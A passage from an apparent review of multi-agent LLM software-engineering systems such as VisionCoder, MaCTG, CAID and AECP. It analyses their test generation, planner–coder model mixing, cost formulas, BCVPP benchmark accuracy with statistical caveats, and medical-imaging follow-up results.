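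*LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) comes closer to measuring whether tests find real bugs. Tests that a model wrote with relevant project information in its prompt caught 69% of 29 historical Python bugs, while general-purpose tests written by people caught 17.2%. The sample is small, and the comparison may put the human tests at a disadvantage, because bugs recorded in a project's history had often got past its existing tests.

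The evidence is mixed on whether good tests lead to better programs. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) covers 5,000 runs in which agents tried to fix reported problems in existing software. Telling the agents to write tests, or to stop writing them, changed the number of problems solved by at most 13 out of 500 for any model, and none of the differences was statistically significant. The agents didn't always follow the instructions, which would hide part of any effect. Many of their test files also did little testing, with more statements that printed values than statements that checked them.

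*REAgent* (2026), however, reports that even imperfect tests can substantially improve results on such tasks. Its agents revise their tests over several rounds, so the difference may come from how carefully the agents write tests and how much they use the results. Both studies concern repairs to existing software. A team building a new program has no older tests, so its own tests probably matter more.

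### Joining each part as soon as it is ready

VisionCoder joins its modules once, at the end. *Effective Strategies for Asynchronous Software Engineering Agents* (Geng and Neubig, 2026) describes CAID, a system that adds each piece to the program as soon as it is finished. CAID uses Git, the standard tool for tracking versions of code and combining changes.

A manager agent first works out which parts of the project depend on which. A part v_j is ready to assign in round t if every part it depends on has already joined the main version of the program:

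Ready_t(v_j) ⇔ v_i ∈ C_t for every dependency v_i of v_j

C_t is the set of parts already in the main version. The three modules of the licence-plate program form a chain, so only one engineer could work at a time. CAID suits projects with more independent parts.

The manager assigns the ready parts to engineer agents. Each engineer then follows the same procedure:

1. It works in a Git worktree, a separate working copy of the project, so it can't overwrite another engineer's unfinished code.
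2. It runs the tests that involve the files it has changed. If there are no suitable tests, it runs the project's default test command or a small part of the program. It has to fix any failure before submitting its work.
3. The manager tries to merge the submitted changes into the main version.
4. If they conflict with changes already there, the engineer copies the latest main version into its worktree, resolves the conflict and submits again.

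The required tests run in the engineer's own copy before the merge, so two changes could pass separately, merge without a conflict and still break the program. But because later engineers start from the latest main version, their tests may expose the problem while the team is still working. In VisionCoder, nobody would see the problem until the program was finished.

Geng and Neubig compared CAID with a single agent on two benchmarks. In Commit0-Lite, agents fill in missing functions in 16 Python libraries, and the score is the share of unit tests that pass. In PaperBench, agents write code to reproduce the main results of 20 research papers, and a language model grades the code. CAID used four engineers on Commit0-Lite and two on PaperBench.

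| Model | Commit0-Lite, one agent | Commit0-Lite, CAID | PaperBench, one agent | PaperBench, CAID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.1% | 59.1% | 57.2% | 63.3% |
| MiniMax 2.5 | 42.3% | 57.0% | 10.5% | 36.1% |
| GLM 4.7 | 42.9% | 46.5% | 38.0% | 45.4% |

CAID scored higher in all six comparisons, although GLM's gain on Commit0-Lite wasn't statistically significant. The gains given in the abstract, 14.7 and 25.6 percentage points, both come from MiniMax. Claude, the strongest model, gained about six points on each benchmark. MiniMax's large gain on PaperBench also reflects a very weak baseline, since the single agent scored zero on 13 of the 20 papers.

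CAID cost roughly three to four times as much as the single agent on Commit0-Lite. It also took longer, even though its engineers worked in parallel, because CAID merges changes one at a time. Doubling the single agent's step limit made little difference to its score, so letting it run longer would not have brought it up to CAID's score.

We can learn little from the Commit0-Lite results about tests that agents write for themselves, because the benchmark supplies the tests and then uses them for scoring. A team working from a written description isn't given tests. PaperBench doesn't supply a test suite either, and the gains there suggest that CAID's way of dividing and merging work can help without one.

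The separate working copies account for part of the gain. Geng and Neubig also ran a version in which the Claude engineer agents shared one copy and the manager told them to stay out of each other's files. It scored 56.1% on Commit0-Lite, about halfway between the single agent and CAID. On PaperBench it scored 55.5%, slightly below the single agent. The files in a Commit0 library already exist and are easy to divide, whereas a PaperBench team has to decide which files to create as it works.

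Separate copies don't make up for a poor division of work. On the simpy library, four engineers working on different files passed 92.1% of the tests. With eight engineers, the manager gave several of them different functions in the same file, and the pass rate fell to 44.3%. On another library, minitorch, two CAID runs passed 8.7% and 34.3% of the tests. In the worse run, the manager never assigned `autodiff.py`, a file that much of the library depends on.

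## Which model plays which role, and what it costs

A manager that fails to assign one file can spoil a whole program, as happened in CAID's worse run on minitorch, whereas a bad function affects only the code that relies on it. This is a reason to use the strongest model for planning, as Zhao and colleagues do in VisionCoder and MaCTG. They give the coding to a much smaller model, mainly to save money.

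### A large planner and a small coder

VisionCoder's decision-makers run on the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, while its Coder and Tester run on a DeepSeek coding model with seven billion parameters. A model this small fits on a single graphics card, so users can run it on their own computer without paying a fee per token. MaCTG keeps this division but uses DeepSeek-V3 to plan and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B to write and test the code. All four models date from 2024.

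The Team Leader has to interpret a loosely worded request, choose a sensible set of modules and write instructions that other agents can follow. The Coder starts from a function signature and a description, so its job needs less judgement. It also uses more tokens, because it writes drafts, reads test code and error messages, and revises the drafts. Zhao and colleagues compare the Coder and Tester to junior engineers whose work needs more checking.

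The coding model had to meet three requirements. It had to follow a role prompt, which some open models couldn't do. It had to handle long inputs, because the Coder also receives examples from the knowledge base. It also had to fit the available hardware, so seven billion parameters isn't necessarily the best size.

VisionCoder's planners run on GPT-4o, the expensive model, and also assemble the program and test its modules. GPT-4o therefore processes every function several times after the small model has written it.

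### Adding up the cost

Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Specialize Roles, Mix Deployments*, calculate the cost of a task by adding up the cost of each role r:

C_task = Σ_r C_r

If the role uses a commercial model, the provider charges by the token:

C_r = p_in N_in + p_cache N_cache + p_out N_out

The three N terms count new input tokens, repeated input tokens that the provider has stored, and output tokens. Each p is the price per token. Stored input is cheaper, which matters because an agent's harness usually resends the earlier conversation with every call.

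Suppose the planners of the expense program read 30,000 tokens and write 5,000, while the implementers read 200,000 and write 40,000. These counts are invented. The prices are the ones that *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* lists for two OpenAI models. GPT-5.6 Sol costs $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens, and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna costs $0.20 and $1.20. Ignoring stored input, the costs are:

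| Planners | Implementers | Planning | Coding | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol | Sol | $0.22 | $1.60 | $1.82 |
| Sol | Luna | $0.22 | $0.09 | $0.31 |
| Luna | Sol | $0.01 | $1.60 | $1.61 |
| Luna | Luna | $0.01 | $0.09 | $0.10 |

Switching the implementers to Luna saves 83%, while switching the planners saves only 11%. The example assumes that Luna needs no more tokens than Sol. If Luna's code fails more tests, the implementers will use more tokens on repairs. In MaCTG, the planners would also cost more, because the Function Coordinator diagnoses each failure.

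Jiang and colleagues measured the cost of each role on five kinds of task. The agent that carried out the plan typically cost about six times as much as the agent that wrote it. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of reported problems in existing software, the ratio was 4.3. The agent that carries out the plan costs more because it rereads the accumulated output of its tools at every step.

A local model has no price per token, but it still takes up hardware:

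C_r = G × p_GPU × T / (3600 × n)

Here G is the number of graphics cards, p_GPU is the hourly cost of one card, T is the number of seconds the role holds them, and n is the number of tasks the team completes in that time. Jiang and colleagues calculate an hourly cost of $1.89 for an Nvidia H100, a data-centre card. About $1.71 of this, or nine tenths, pays for the equipment over three years, and $0.18 pays for electricity.

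### What MaCTG's 89% saving covers

Zhao and colleagues compared the cost and accuracy of MaCTG, ChatDev and MetaGPT. ChatDev cost the most, at more than $5 with GPT-3.5 and over 34% more with GPT-4o, which they attribute to redundant messages between its agents. MetaGPT cost less than ChatDev but was still expensive. Besides its main pair, they ran MaCTG with four others:

| Planner | Implementer |
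|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-7B |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Mistral-7B |
| GPT-3.5 | Qwen2.5-7B |
| GPT-3.5 | Claude 3.7 |

The last pair reverses the usual arrangement, with an old, weak planner and a strong commercial coder from early 2025.

With the best mix of models, MaCTG cost 89.09% less than "standard multi-agent settings", or about a ninth as much. In their cost analysis, Zhao and colleagues don't say which systems these are, or whether ChatDev's $5 paid for one project or all 90 in BCVPP. It probably paid for all 90. Taking 89.09% off ChatDev's two costs leaves roughly 55 to 73 cents, which would be less than a cent per project when spread over 90 projects. VisionCoder also completed the licence-plate project for less than a cent. If this reading is right, ChatDev cost about six or seven cents per project, and MaCTG saved only a few cents on each.

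The dollar figures also appear to leave out the hardware for the local model. MaCTG ran on a server with two Nvidia A6000 graphics cards. VisionCoder's licence-plate project took just under ten minutes, so suppose a MaCTG project kept both cards busy for that long. At 55 cents an hour per card, which is Jiang and colleagues' reference price for a different card, the formula gives

2 × $0.55 × 600 / 3600 ≈ $0.18

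This alone is more than ChatDev's estimated cost for the same project. Running several projects at once would reduce the cost per project, and somebody who already owns idle cards would pay little beyond the electricity. But a user who has to buy or rent the hardware for a few projects could end up saving nothing.

The comparison also can't show how much of the saving comes from mixing models, because the three systems differ in both the models they use and the number of messages their agents exchange. Zhao and colleagues found that planners used more tokens when they reasoned separately, even though they exchanged fewer messages. A cleaner test would run MaCTG with DeepSeek-V3 in every role, but none of the pairs Zhao and colleagues list does this.

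### Upgrading the leader and the workers

AECP offers a more direct test because the system stays the same while the models change. Xue and colleagues ran it on the NL2Repo libraries with Claude Opus 4.8 and the much cheaper DeepSeek-V4-Flash, both released in 2026.

| Leader | Workers | Hidden-test pass rate | Time (seconds) | Cost per library |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 42.5% | 1,180 | $0.12 |
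| Claude Opus 4.8 | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 50.2% | 1,287 | $0.69 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 68.0% | 775 | $2.03 |

Upgrading the leader added 7.7 points for 57 cents. Upgrading the workers as well added another 17.8 points for $1.34. Each upgrade bought about 13 points per dollar, so a strong leader was no better value than strong workers. Xue and colleagues didn't try a cheap leader with strong workers.

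The mixed team also did worse than a single agent using the leader's model, Opus 4.8, which passed 65% of the tests in the main experiment. AECP's workers have a harder job than VisionCoder's Coder because the leader's plan leaves many decisions to them.

Jiang and colleagues tried many more pairs on SWE-bench Lite. One model wrote a plan for fixing the problem, and another searched the code, edited it and ran tests. Some of their results were:

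| Planner | Coder | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 | 68.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 76.2% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | GPT-5.4 | 48.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | MiniMax-M2.7 | 20.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | GPT-OSS-20B | 11.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | GLM-5.1 | 44.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-5.1 | 72.0% |

MiniMax-M2.7 was the cheapest of the four commercial models in the study, yet it scored highest of all as the coder when GPT-5.4 planned, at about two cents per problem. When the coder was GPT-OSS-20B, a small model that users can run themselves, the same planner solved only 11.8% of the problems. This pair is closer to VisionCoder's, although the study's task of fixing a problem somewhere in a large codebase is harder than writing one function from a signature.

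The last two rows go against the rule that the planner should be the stronger model. GLM-5.1 did better with a plan from the open model GPT-OSS-120B than with one from GPT-5.4, but the evidence is thin. All eight results with GLM-5.1 as the coder are multiples of 4%, which suggests that those runs covered only 25 problems. If so, the gap between 44% and 72% is seven problems.

*Can AI Models Direct Each Other?* (2026) pairs a strong manager that can only write text with a weaker worker that writes the code, and argues that having the stronger model direct the weaker one is essential for software tasks. Jiang and colleagues' results, however, suggest that whether this is true depends on the particular models and on how well one can use the other's plans.

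### Cheap explorers

*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* tests which jobs a lead can pass to cheap workers and how much the lead's own model matters. The main benchmark, ProgramBench, has 200 tasks. In each, the agents get a program they can run and its documentation, but not its source code, and must write a new program that behaves the same way.

In the first setup, a Sol lead wrote all the code, while Luna workers only explored the original program and reported what they found. This team improved on a single Sol agent by 47.5% as much as an all-Sol team did, for 13.9% of the extra cost. With sixteen Luna explorers, it came within 1.4 points of the all-Sol team and cost 70% less. But when the Luna workers wrote code, the team scored lower than a single Sol agent and cost more.

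*Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* calls the exploration "planning", but the Luna workers gathered facts while Sol designed the program, so their role differed from that of VisionCoder's planners. The results therefore support using a strong decision-maker and count against using cheap implementers. GPT-5.6 Terra, a mid-priced lead, scored about 10% lower with Luna workers than Sol did alone, so cheap help didn't make up for a weaker lead.

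Small coders may look better in MaCTG because more of the planning is done in advance. On ProgramBench, nobody supplies a list of functions, and a worker's code has to fit a program that the lead is still working out. On Commit0-Lite, where the files and function signatures already exist, the same researchers found that coding was the most useful job to delegate. BCVPP's projects are also far smaller than some ProgramBench programs, such as the PHP interpreter.

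Training models for their roles may also help. *Dr. MAS* (2026), a method for training teams of models together, reports that giving the two lower-level agents three billion parameters instead of seven cut costs by 41.8% and left performance on search tasks nearly unchanged, though this result may not carry over to writing software. *Not Every Agent Needs the Strongest Model* (2026) chooses each agent's model and prompt together, since a clearer prompt may let a cheaper model do the same job.

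### Waiting time

A cheaper team can be slower. AECP's all-Opus team cost almost three times as much as the mixed team but finished 40% sooner. MaCTG's local model also generates code slowly, and Zhao and colleagues say MaCTG's running time is comparable to ChatDev's.

The cost of a project adds up over all the agents, but the waiting time depends on how much of the work can happen at once. Suppose module i takes time t_i, and a module can't start until the modules it depends on are ready. With k implementers working at the same speed, the total time T is at least

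T ≥ max(L, W/k)

W is the sum of all the module times, and L is the time for the longest chain of dependent modules. If six modules take ten minutes each, with three in a chain and three independent, one implementer needs 60 minutes and two need at least 30. Six implementers also need 30, because the chain takes that long however many agents are available. Writing the modules takes about the same number of tokens in each case.

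Fixing the interfaces early can shorten the chain. VisionCoder's signatures and AECP's stubs let an implementer write calls to a function that doesn't exist yet. The implementer can't fully test the calling code and the function together until both are finished, so part of the delay remains. With a local model, agents that work in parallel also have to share graphics cards.

Coordination takes time too. On ProgramBench, all-Sol teams took 3.5 to 3.8 times as long as a single Sol agent when the lead waited for its workers, and 1.4 to 3.1 times as long when the lead kept working in the meantime. In the fastest of these teams, the lead had only minimal instructions and often acted on partial results or ended the task before the workers had finished. That team scored about six points lower than the version whose lead waited.

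Xue and colleagues cut the waiting time by letting AECP's leader choose the team's size. For the 39 libraries the leader gave to one worker, the average time fell from 749 seconds with three workers to 403 seconds, and the pass rate stayed at 82%. Across all 104 libraries, the average fell from 786 to 639 seconds with no change in the score.

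## Accuracy on simple, medium and hard projects

Zhao and colleagues measured MaCTG's accuracy on BCVPP (Basic Computer Vision Python Programming), a set of 90 image-processing projects that they compiled themselves. It has 30 simple projects, 50 medium ones and 10 hard ones. MaCTG solved most of the projects at every level, and its lead over other systems was largest, in percentage terms, on the hard ones. However, that lead depends on very few projects, and the systems ran on different models.

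### What the projects ask for

Each project names an image file and describes what to do with it. These are examples from the three levels:

- Simple: rescale an image twice, once up and once down, and save both results.
- Medium: sharpen an image with a given grid of numbers, blur the result with a Gaussian filter of a stated size and strength, and save it.
- Hard: expand a small sample of texture to 128 × 128 pixels with the Efros–Leung algorithm, and save it.

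The grid in the medium example is

```
 0  -1   0
-1   5  -1
 0  -1   0
```

The filter multiplies each pixel's brightness by five and subtracts the brightness of the four pixels next to it. If a pixel has a value of 100 and its neighbours have 90, 90, 100 and 100, the new value is 500 − 380 = 120. Where every pixel is 100, the result is still 100, so the filter strengthens edges and leaves flat areas unchanged. The request gives the order of the steps, all the numbers and the name of the OpenCV function for the blur. A working program needs only a few lines, although BCVPP counts most medium projects as having two or three modules.

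The hard example leaves much more to the agents, because the request names the Efros–Leung algorithm but describes none of its steps. The algorithm builds a texture one pixel at a time. For each empty pixel at the edge of the finished area, it looks for places in the original sample with similar surroundings, picks one of the best matches at random and copies its central pixel.

The simple projects come from OpenCV_Projects, a collection of about 55 beginners' problems on GitHub. Zhao and colleagues chose 30 that need at most two modules. They had OpenAI's o1 model combine elements of these into 100 longer projects. Many of the results had steps with no logical connection, so the researchers revised them and kept 50 as the medium level. They selected the ten hard projects separately.

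The projects' origins affect how to interpret the scores. The GitHub collection has been public since 2019, so any of the models may have seen solutions to the simple projects during training. All 50 medium projects recombine material from the same 30 projects, so a system that can't do one common operation may fail several of them.

### Two kinds of difficulty

Zhao and colleagues call a project hard if it needs more modules and more expertise, and they also made the instructions for these projects vaguer. A hard request typically gives only the input image and the desired result. Because at least two things change with the difficulty level, readers can't tell from a low score on hard projects whether a system struggled with the size of the program or with the missing instructions.

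The licence-plate project, with its three modules and short request, has both kinds of difficulty. The texture project differs because a fairly short program can carry out the whole algorithm. A system may fail it because it lacks the details of the Efros–Leung algorithm, and dividing the project into modules wouldn't help much with that. To separate the two kinds of difficulty, one could give each system the same ten projects twice, once with the short request and once with every step written out.

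### Judging the output

For each project, Zhao and colleagues ran the generated program on the image and compared its output with that of a reference program. A project scores 1 if the two match and 0 if they don't, and accuracy is the average score over all projects. This is a much better measure than ChatDev's original ones, because a program that runs but produces the wrong picture scores 0.

Requiring an exact match can be too strict, however. The texture project specifies a random seed of 0, so that the reference program uses the same random numbers every time. If another correct program fills in the pixels in a different order, it will apply those numbers differently and produce an equally good texture that doesn't match. Zhao and colleagues also checked outputs by hand. A person can accept a valid picture that differs from the reference, but the score then depends partly on that person's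 judgement.

### Scores at each level

The table gives pass@1 for MaCTG, two phase-based teams and three single models. The last column converts the percentages into numbers of projects.

| System | Simple | Medium | Hard | Projects solved (of 90) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaCTG | 90% | 78% | 80% | 74 |
| DeepSeek-R1 alone | 83% | 72% | 50% | 66 |
| OpenAI o1 alone | 80% | 62% | 60% | 61 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet alone | 77% | 62% | 40% | 58 |
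| ChatDev with GPT-4o | 70% | 54% | 30% | 51 |
| MetaGPT with GPT-4o | 53% | 44% | 20% | 40 |
| ChatDev with GPT-3.5 | 53% | 24% | 0% | 28 |

MaCTG's accuracy was only ten percentage points lower on hard projects than on simple ones, and it was slightly higher on hard projects than on medium ones. Every other system also did worse on hard projects than on simple ones, usually by a wide margin.

Zhao and colleagues explain this by the team's structure. On simple projects, where the planners form a short chain, most of the benefit comes from testing. On medium projects, the planners can divide the work precisely enough for a small model to write each function. On hard projects, where the request doesn't list the steps, several planners work them out together and correct each other. Zhao and colleagues attribute the low scores of ChatDev and MetaGPT to overloaded agents.

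The pattern fits that explanation, but it looks stronger in percentages than in numbers of projects. In percentage terms, MaCTG's lead over DeepSeek-R1, the best single model, grows from 7 points on simple projects to 30 on hard ones. But MaCTG solved only two more simple projects, three more medium ones and three more hard ones. The lead on hard projects looks so large because each one is worth ten points.

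### How 83% became 94%

Zhao and colleagues posted the VisionCoder paper on 25 October 2024, reporting a headline accuracy of 72.22% on BCVPP. They replaced it on 21 April 2025 with the MaCTG paper, which reported 83.33%. The version that ICSE published in April 2026 reports 94.44%.

Accuracy rose from 72% to 83% with a new design and new models. The further rise to 94.44% comes from switching the measure from pass@1 to pass@5, as MaCTG's pass@1 stayed at 83.33%. The abstract of the ICSE version calls the 94.44% simply "accuracy", so it is easy to mistake for an improvement of eleven points.

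Pass@5 is less misleading for image processing than for many other programs, because a user who gets five pictures can often see which one has the right crop or a convincing texture. But nobody can tell by eye whether a program blurred an image with exactly the requested strength, and many of the medium projects ask for that kind of precision.

MaCTG failed five of the 90 projects on all five attempts. If every project had the same 83% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of a given project failing five times in a row would be (1/6)⁵, or about one in 7,800, and MaCTG would almost certainly have solved all 90. Some failures were therefore bad luck that another attempt could fix, but others came from something MaCTG consistently couldn't do.

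The pass@1 result also contains a small arithmetical error. The three levels correspond to 27, 39 and 8 projects, which add up to 74, or 82.2%, but the stated total of 83.33% corresponds to 75. The row for CodeLLaMA, an older open model, has a similar mismatch, with levels that add up to 25 projects and a total that corresponds to 24. An error of one project doesn't change the ranking, but at the hard level it changes the score by ten points.

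### MaCTG without some of its parts

Zhao and colleagues removed one mechanism at a time to find out what each contributes. In the first ablation below, they removed the tests and corrections at function and module level. In the second, the planners no longer saw each other's plans or received corrections from their leader. In the third, the planners exchanged only the tasks, and each reasoned at length on its own. The simple scores in the last two rows were derived from the totals.

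| Version of MaCTG | Simple | Medium | Hard | Projects solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90% | 78% | 80% | 74 |
| No multi-level validation | 73% | 56% | 20% | 52 |
| No shared plans or corrections from leaders | 77% | 62% | 30% | 57 |
| Planners reason separately | 70% | 32% | 30% | 40 |

All three changes lowered accuracy at every level, and each reduced the number of hard projects solved from eight to two or three. For the removal of shared plans, the text of the 2025 version gives a loss of 14 points on medium projects and 20 on hard ones, but its table shows losses of 16 and 50. The researchers may have updated the table but not the text.

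The complete MaCTG system solved nine of the ten hard projects in at least one of five attempts (pass@5), while the version without validation solved three. The complete system solved eight in a single attempt, far more than the other version solved in five. Repeated attempts help when a system sometimes gets a project right by chance, and the version without validation seldom did so on these projects.

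The third ablation explains some of the drop in accuracy. Planners that worked separately didn't know the names of the other modules' files, so their code referred to files that didn't exist. This may be why the medium score fell so far, from 39 projects to 16. A wrong filename can make a two-module program fail even when both modules are otherwise correct, a risk that simple programs often avoid because they have only one module.

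These experiments are better evidence than the comparison with ChatDev, because the complete and reduced versions use the same design apart from the missing part. They show that MaCTG needs its checks and shared plans, but not that dividing the work is better than leaving it to one model. All three reduced versions solved fewer projects than DeepSeek-R1 did alone, even though each is still a module-based team with several planners and separate coders. This suggests that dividing the work creates problems of its own, which the other mechanisms have to overcome.

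### How much ten projects can show

If MaCTG solved eight hard projects out of ten, its success rate on similar projects could be well above or below 80%. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values:

(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1−p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed success rate, n is the number of projects, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. Roughly speaking, if researchers repeated the whole experiment many times with new projects, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate. For MaCTG the intervals are:

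| Level | Solved | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | 27 of 30 | 74% to 97% |
| Medium | 39 of 50 | 65% to 87% |
| Hard | 8 of 10 | 49% to 94% |

MaCTG's true success rate on hard projects could be as high as its rate on simple ones or much lower, so the results don't show whether its accuracy falls as projects get harder. DeepSeek-R1 solved five of the ten hard projects. Its confidence interval is 24% to 76%, and most of it overlaps with MaCTG's. A test would need about 40 hard projects to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between success rates of 80% and 50%, treating the two systems' results as independent.

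A paired test makes better use of the data because all the systems attempted the same projects. Zhao and colleagues compared MaCTG with DeepSeek-R1 using McNemar's test, which counts only the projects that one system solved and the other didn't. If the two were equally good, each should solve about half of these. The p-value was 0.344, so two equally good systems would differ by at least this much about a third of the time.

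The test gives that p-value if the systems disagreed on ten projects and MaCTG won seven of them, a net lead of four. MaCTG's published lead is eight projects at pass@1 and five at pass@5, so the test probably uses the pass@5 results. But ten disagreements can't produce a lead of five, since a seven–three split gives four and an eight–two split gives six. Either the table or the test appears to be off by one project.

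The pass@1 results are a little more favourable to MaCTG, but they aren't conclusive either. MaCTG solved eight more projects than DeepSeek-R1, and McNemar's test gives a p-value below 0.05 only if DeepSeek-R1 solved at most two of the 16 projects that MaCTG failed. If DeepSeek-R1 solved three of them, then MaCTG solved 11 of the 14 projects that only one system solved, and the p-value is 0.057. Two systems built on different models could easily differ on more than 14 projects.

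The ablations give much stronger evidence when all 90 projects are included. In the worst case for MaCTG, the version without validation would have solved all 16 of the projects that the complete system failed. The complete system would then have solved 38 projects that the other version failed, while the reverse would be true of 16, for a p-value of about 0.004. The same worst case for shared plans gives counts of 33 and 16, and a p-value of about 0.02. So both mechanisms very probably helped, although the medium projects overlap, which makes the evidence somewhat weaker than these p-values indicate.

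Without validation, the number of hard projects solved at pass@5 falls from nine of ten to three, a drop of borderline statistical significance. The p-value is 0.031 if the version without validation also failed the one project that the complete system failed, and 0.070 if it solved that project. The drop of 60 percentage points is probably real, but its size is very uncertain.

Every pass@1 score in the comparison corresponds to a whole number of projects, as it would if each system had one counted attempt per project. The tests therefore give little evidence of how much a system's score varies between runs. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that MaCTG's plans vary, and its pass@5 score shows that at least ten projects failed on the counted attempt but succeeded on another.

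### Which models the systems used

MaCTG's planners ran on DeepSeek-V3, while ChatDev and MetaGPT used GPT-4o or GPT-3.5. A better model can raise a team's score without changing how its agents work together. ChatDev solved 28 projects with GPT-3.5 and 51 with GPT-4o, and that gain is as large as MaCTG's lead over ChatDev with GPT-4o. Without a run of ChatDev on DeepSeek-V3, or of MaCTG on GPT-4o in every role, one can't tell how much of MaCTG's lead comes from its design.

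The comparison also lacks the most useful baseline, DeepSeek-V3 working alone, and nobody has published that score. DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-R1 from the same base model as V3, but R1 writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers and is usually better at difficult problems. V3 alone would probably score below R1's 73%, in which case MaCTG's structure added more than the table shows.

The 2024 VisionCoder paper comes closer to a fair test, because it includes a run of GPT-4o, the model behind VisionCoder's planners, working alone. Zhao and colleagues also listed the total cost of each run:

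| System | Projects solved | Cost for all 90 projects |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o alone | 58 | $0.26 |
| VisionCoder | 65 | $0.32 |
| ChatDev with GPT-4o | 51 | $7.83 |
| MetaGPT with GPT-4o | 40 | $5.59 |
| MaCTG | 74 | $0.61 |

GPT-4o alone did better than ChatDev and MetaGPT, the two phase-based teams that used it, at a small fraction of the cost. The teams' conversations and documents seem to have made the results worse on these short projects. This supports Zhao and colleagues' criticism of phase-based teams, but it is also an argument for using no team.

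VisionCoder solved seven more projects than GPT-4o alone for six cents more, not counting the hardware for its local model. This is modest evidence for using a module-based team. By McNemar's test, the lead is significant only if GPT-4o solved at most one project that VisionCoder failed. VisionCoder also had a knowledge base on image processing and could run and correct its code, so GPT-4o might have closed the gap with the same examples and error messages.

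MaCTG's claimed cost saving of 89.09% is relative to MetaGPT, which cost $5.59 compared with MaCTG's 61 cents. MaCTG cost more than twice as much as GPT-4o alone, but solved 16 more projects.

Zhao and colleagues built VisionCoder, MaCTG and BCVPP, the benchmark they used to test both systems. Any changes they made after seeing where VisionCoder failed would tend to favour MaCTG on the same projects, an advantage that ChatDev and MetaGPT did not have. Testing on new projects written after the design of MaCTG was final would avoid this problem.

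All of these models are now old; the newest in the 2025 comparison, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, came out in February 2025. Current models can build large parts of whole libraries, so they would probably solve nearly all of the simple and medium BCVPP projects without a team. The benchmark is still a useful record of how teams performed with the models of 2024 and early 2025, but it provides little evidence about whether a team is worthwhile today.

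### MaCTG on medical images

The VisionCoder group has since moved from BCVPP to harder tasks in medical imaging. In *Towards Fully Automated Medical Imaging Code Generation via Validation-Based Context Engineering*, Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2026) compared MaCTG with other systems, including their new system, AutoMedImg, on six sets of medical scans. Each system had to write a complete program that trains a neural network to analyse the scans. The network outlines organs or other structures in five of the datasets and identifies which organ a scan contains in the sixth, OrganMNIST3D.

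The score for outlining is the Dice coefficient:

Dice = 2|A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

A is the area the network marks, and B is the correct area. If each covers 100 pixels and they overlap on 51, the score is 0.51. A perfect outline scores 1. For OrganMNIST3D, the score is the fraction of scans the network identifies correctly.

The researchers also counted how often a person had to step in, for example to correct an error or suggest a design. They ran each system three times on each dataset and reported the best run. MetaGPT X is a newer version of MetaGPT.

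| Dataset | MaCTG | MetaGPT X | AutoMedImg with Claude Opus 4.5 | Human interventions for MaCTG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OrganMNIST3D (11 kinds of organ) | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Promise12 (prostate) | 0.87 | 0.88 | 0.95 | 2 |
| FLARE21 (4 abdominal organs) | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.88 | 3 |
| ACDC (3 heart structures) | 0.63 | 0.78 | 0.90 | 4 |
| BTCV (13 abdominal organs) | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.77 | 2 |
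| FLARE22 (13 organs, few labelled scans) | 0.51 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 3 |

MaCTG needed help on every dataset, but it needed fewer interventions overall than MetaGPT X (15 against 20). It scored similarly to or better than MetaGPT X on the three easiest datasets and much lower on the other three. Its disadvantage against MetaGPT X was largest on the hard tasks, whereas on BCVPP it had beaten MetaGPT most clearly at the hard level. The results table doesn't list the models behind MetaGPT X and MaCTG, so the difference may again come partly from the models.

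Zhao and colleagues attribute MaCTG's low scores to a lack of medical knowledge. Its agents can test whether a program runs, but they can't tell when its design is unsuitable for the scans. The details for BTCV suggest that this explanation is incomplete. MaCTG and the version of AutoMedImg that uses DeepSeek-V3.2 chose the same preprocessing steps, the same kind of network and nearly the same ways of varying the training images. MaCTG still scored 0.52 and AutoMedImg 0.77, so some of the difference must come from how the programs implemented those choices.

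The same work compares a team with a single agent that uses the same model, a test that BCVPP lacks. Both used Claude Opus 4.5 and had the same knowledge bases, checks and shared memory. The single agent's programs scored 10.2% lower on average, needed 1.33 more interventions and took ten minutes longer to produce. Zhao and colleagues say the quality was lower mainly because an agent that checks its own work tends to approve its earlier decisions, and because a single agent has to discard parts of the plan when its context window fills up.

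This is the group's best evidence for teams, but it covers only six datasets and one kind of program. Dividing the work is also easier than in BCVPP. AutoMedImg's planners don't have to work out how to split the project, because every medical program has the same four modules, which load the data, define the network, train it and use it.

Testing mattered in AutoMedImg, as it had in MaCTG. When the researchers removed the tests that run each module, interventions rose by an average of 3.5 per dataset. Removing the final test of the assembled program, which MaCTG lacks, added 2.5. That test can catch, for example, a data module that stores a scan under the name `image` when the network module looks for `data`. Quality fell most, by 13.7%, when the researchers removed the medical knowledge bases. It fell less when they replaced the team with a single agent.

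*Validation-Gated ML Pipeline Synthesis with Expert-Grounded Self-Evolving Skills* (Zhao, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the group's next system, EvoML, which appeared in November 2026. It has a simpler structure, with three agents that all run on GPT-5.5. One agent carries out every stage, from preparing the data to exporting the finished program, and calls OpenAI's Codex when it needs to adapt a script. A second agent checks the result of each stage before the next one begins. The third reviews the completed run and improves the instructions for future projects. EvoML has no Module Leaders or Function Coordinators, and it doesn't use an expensive model for planning and a cheap one for coding. In an evaluation against other automated machine-learning systems and commercial coding tools, it produced the best final models on all eight datasets.

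## When a team beats a single agent on whole repositories

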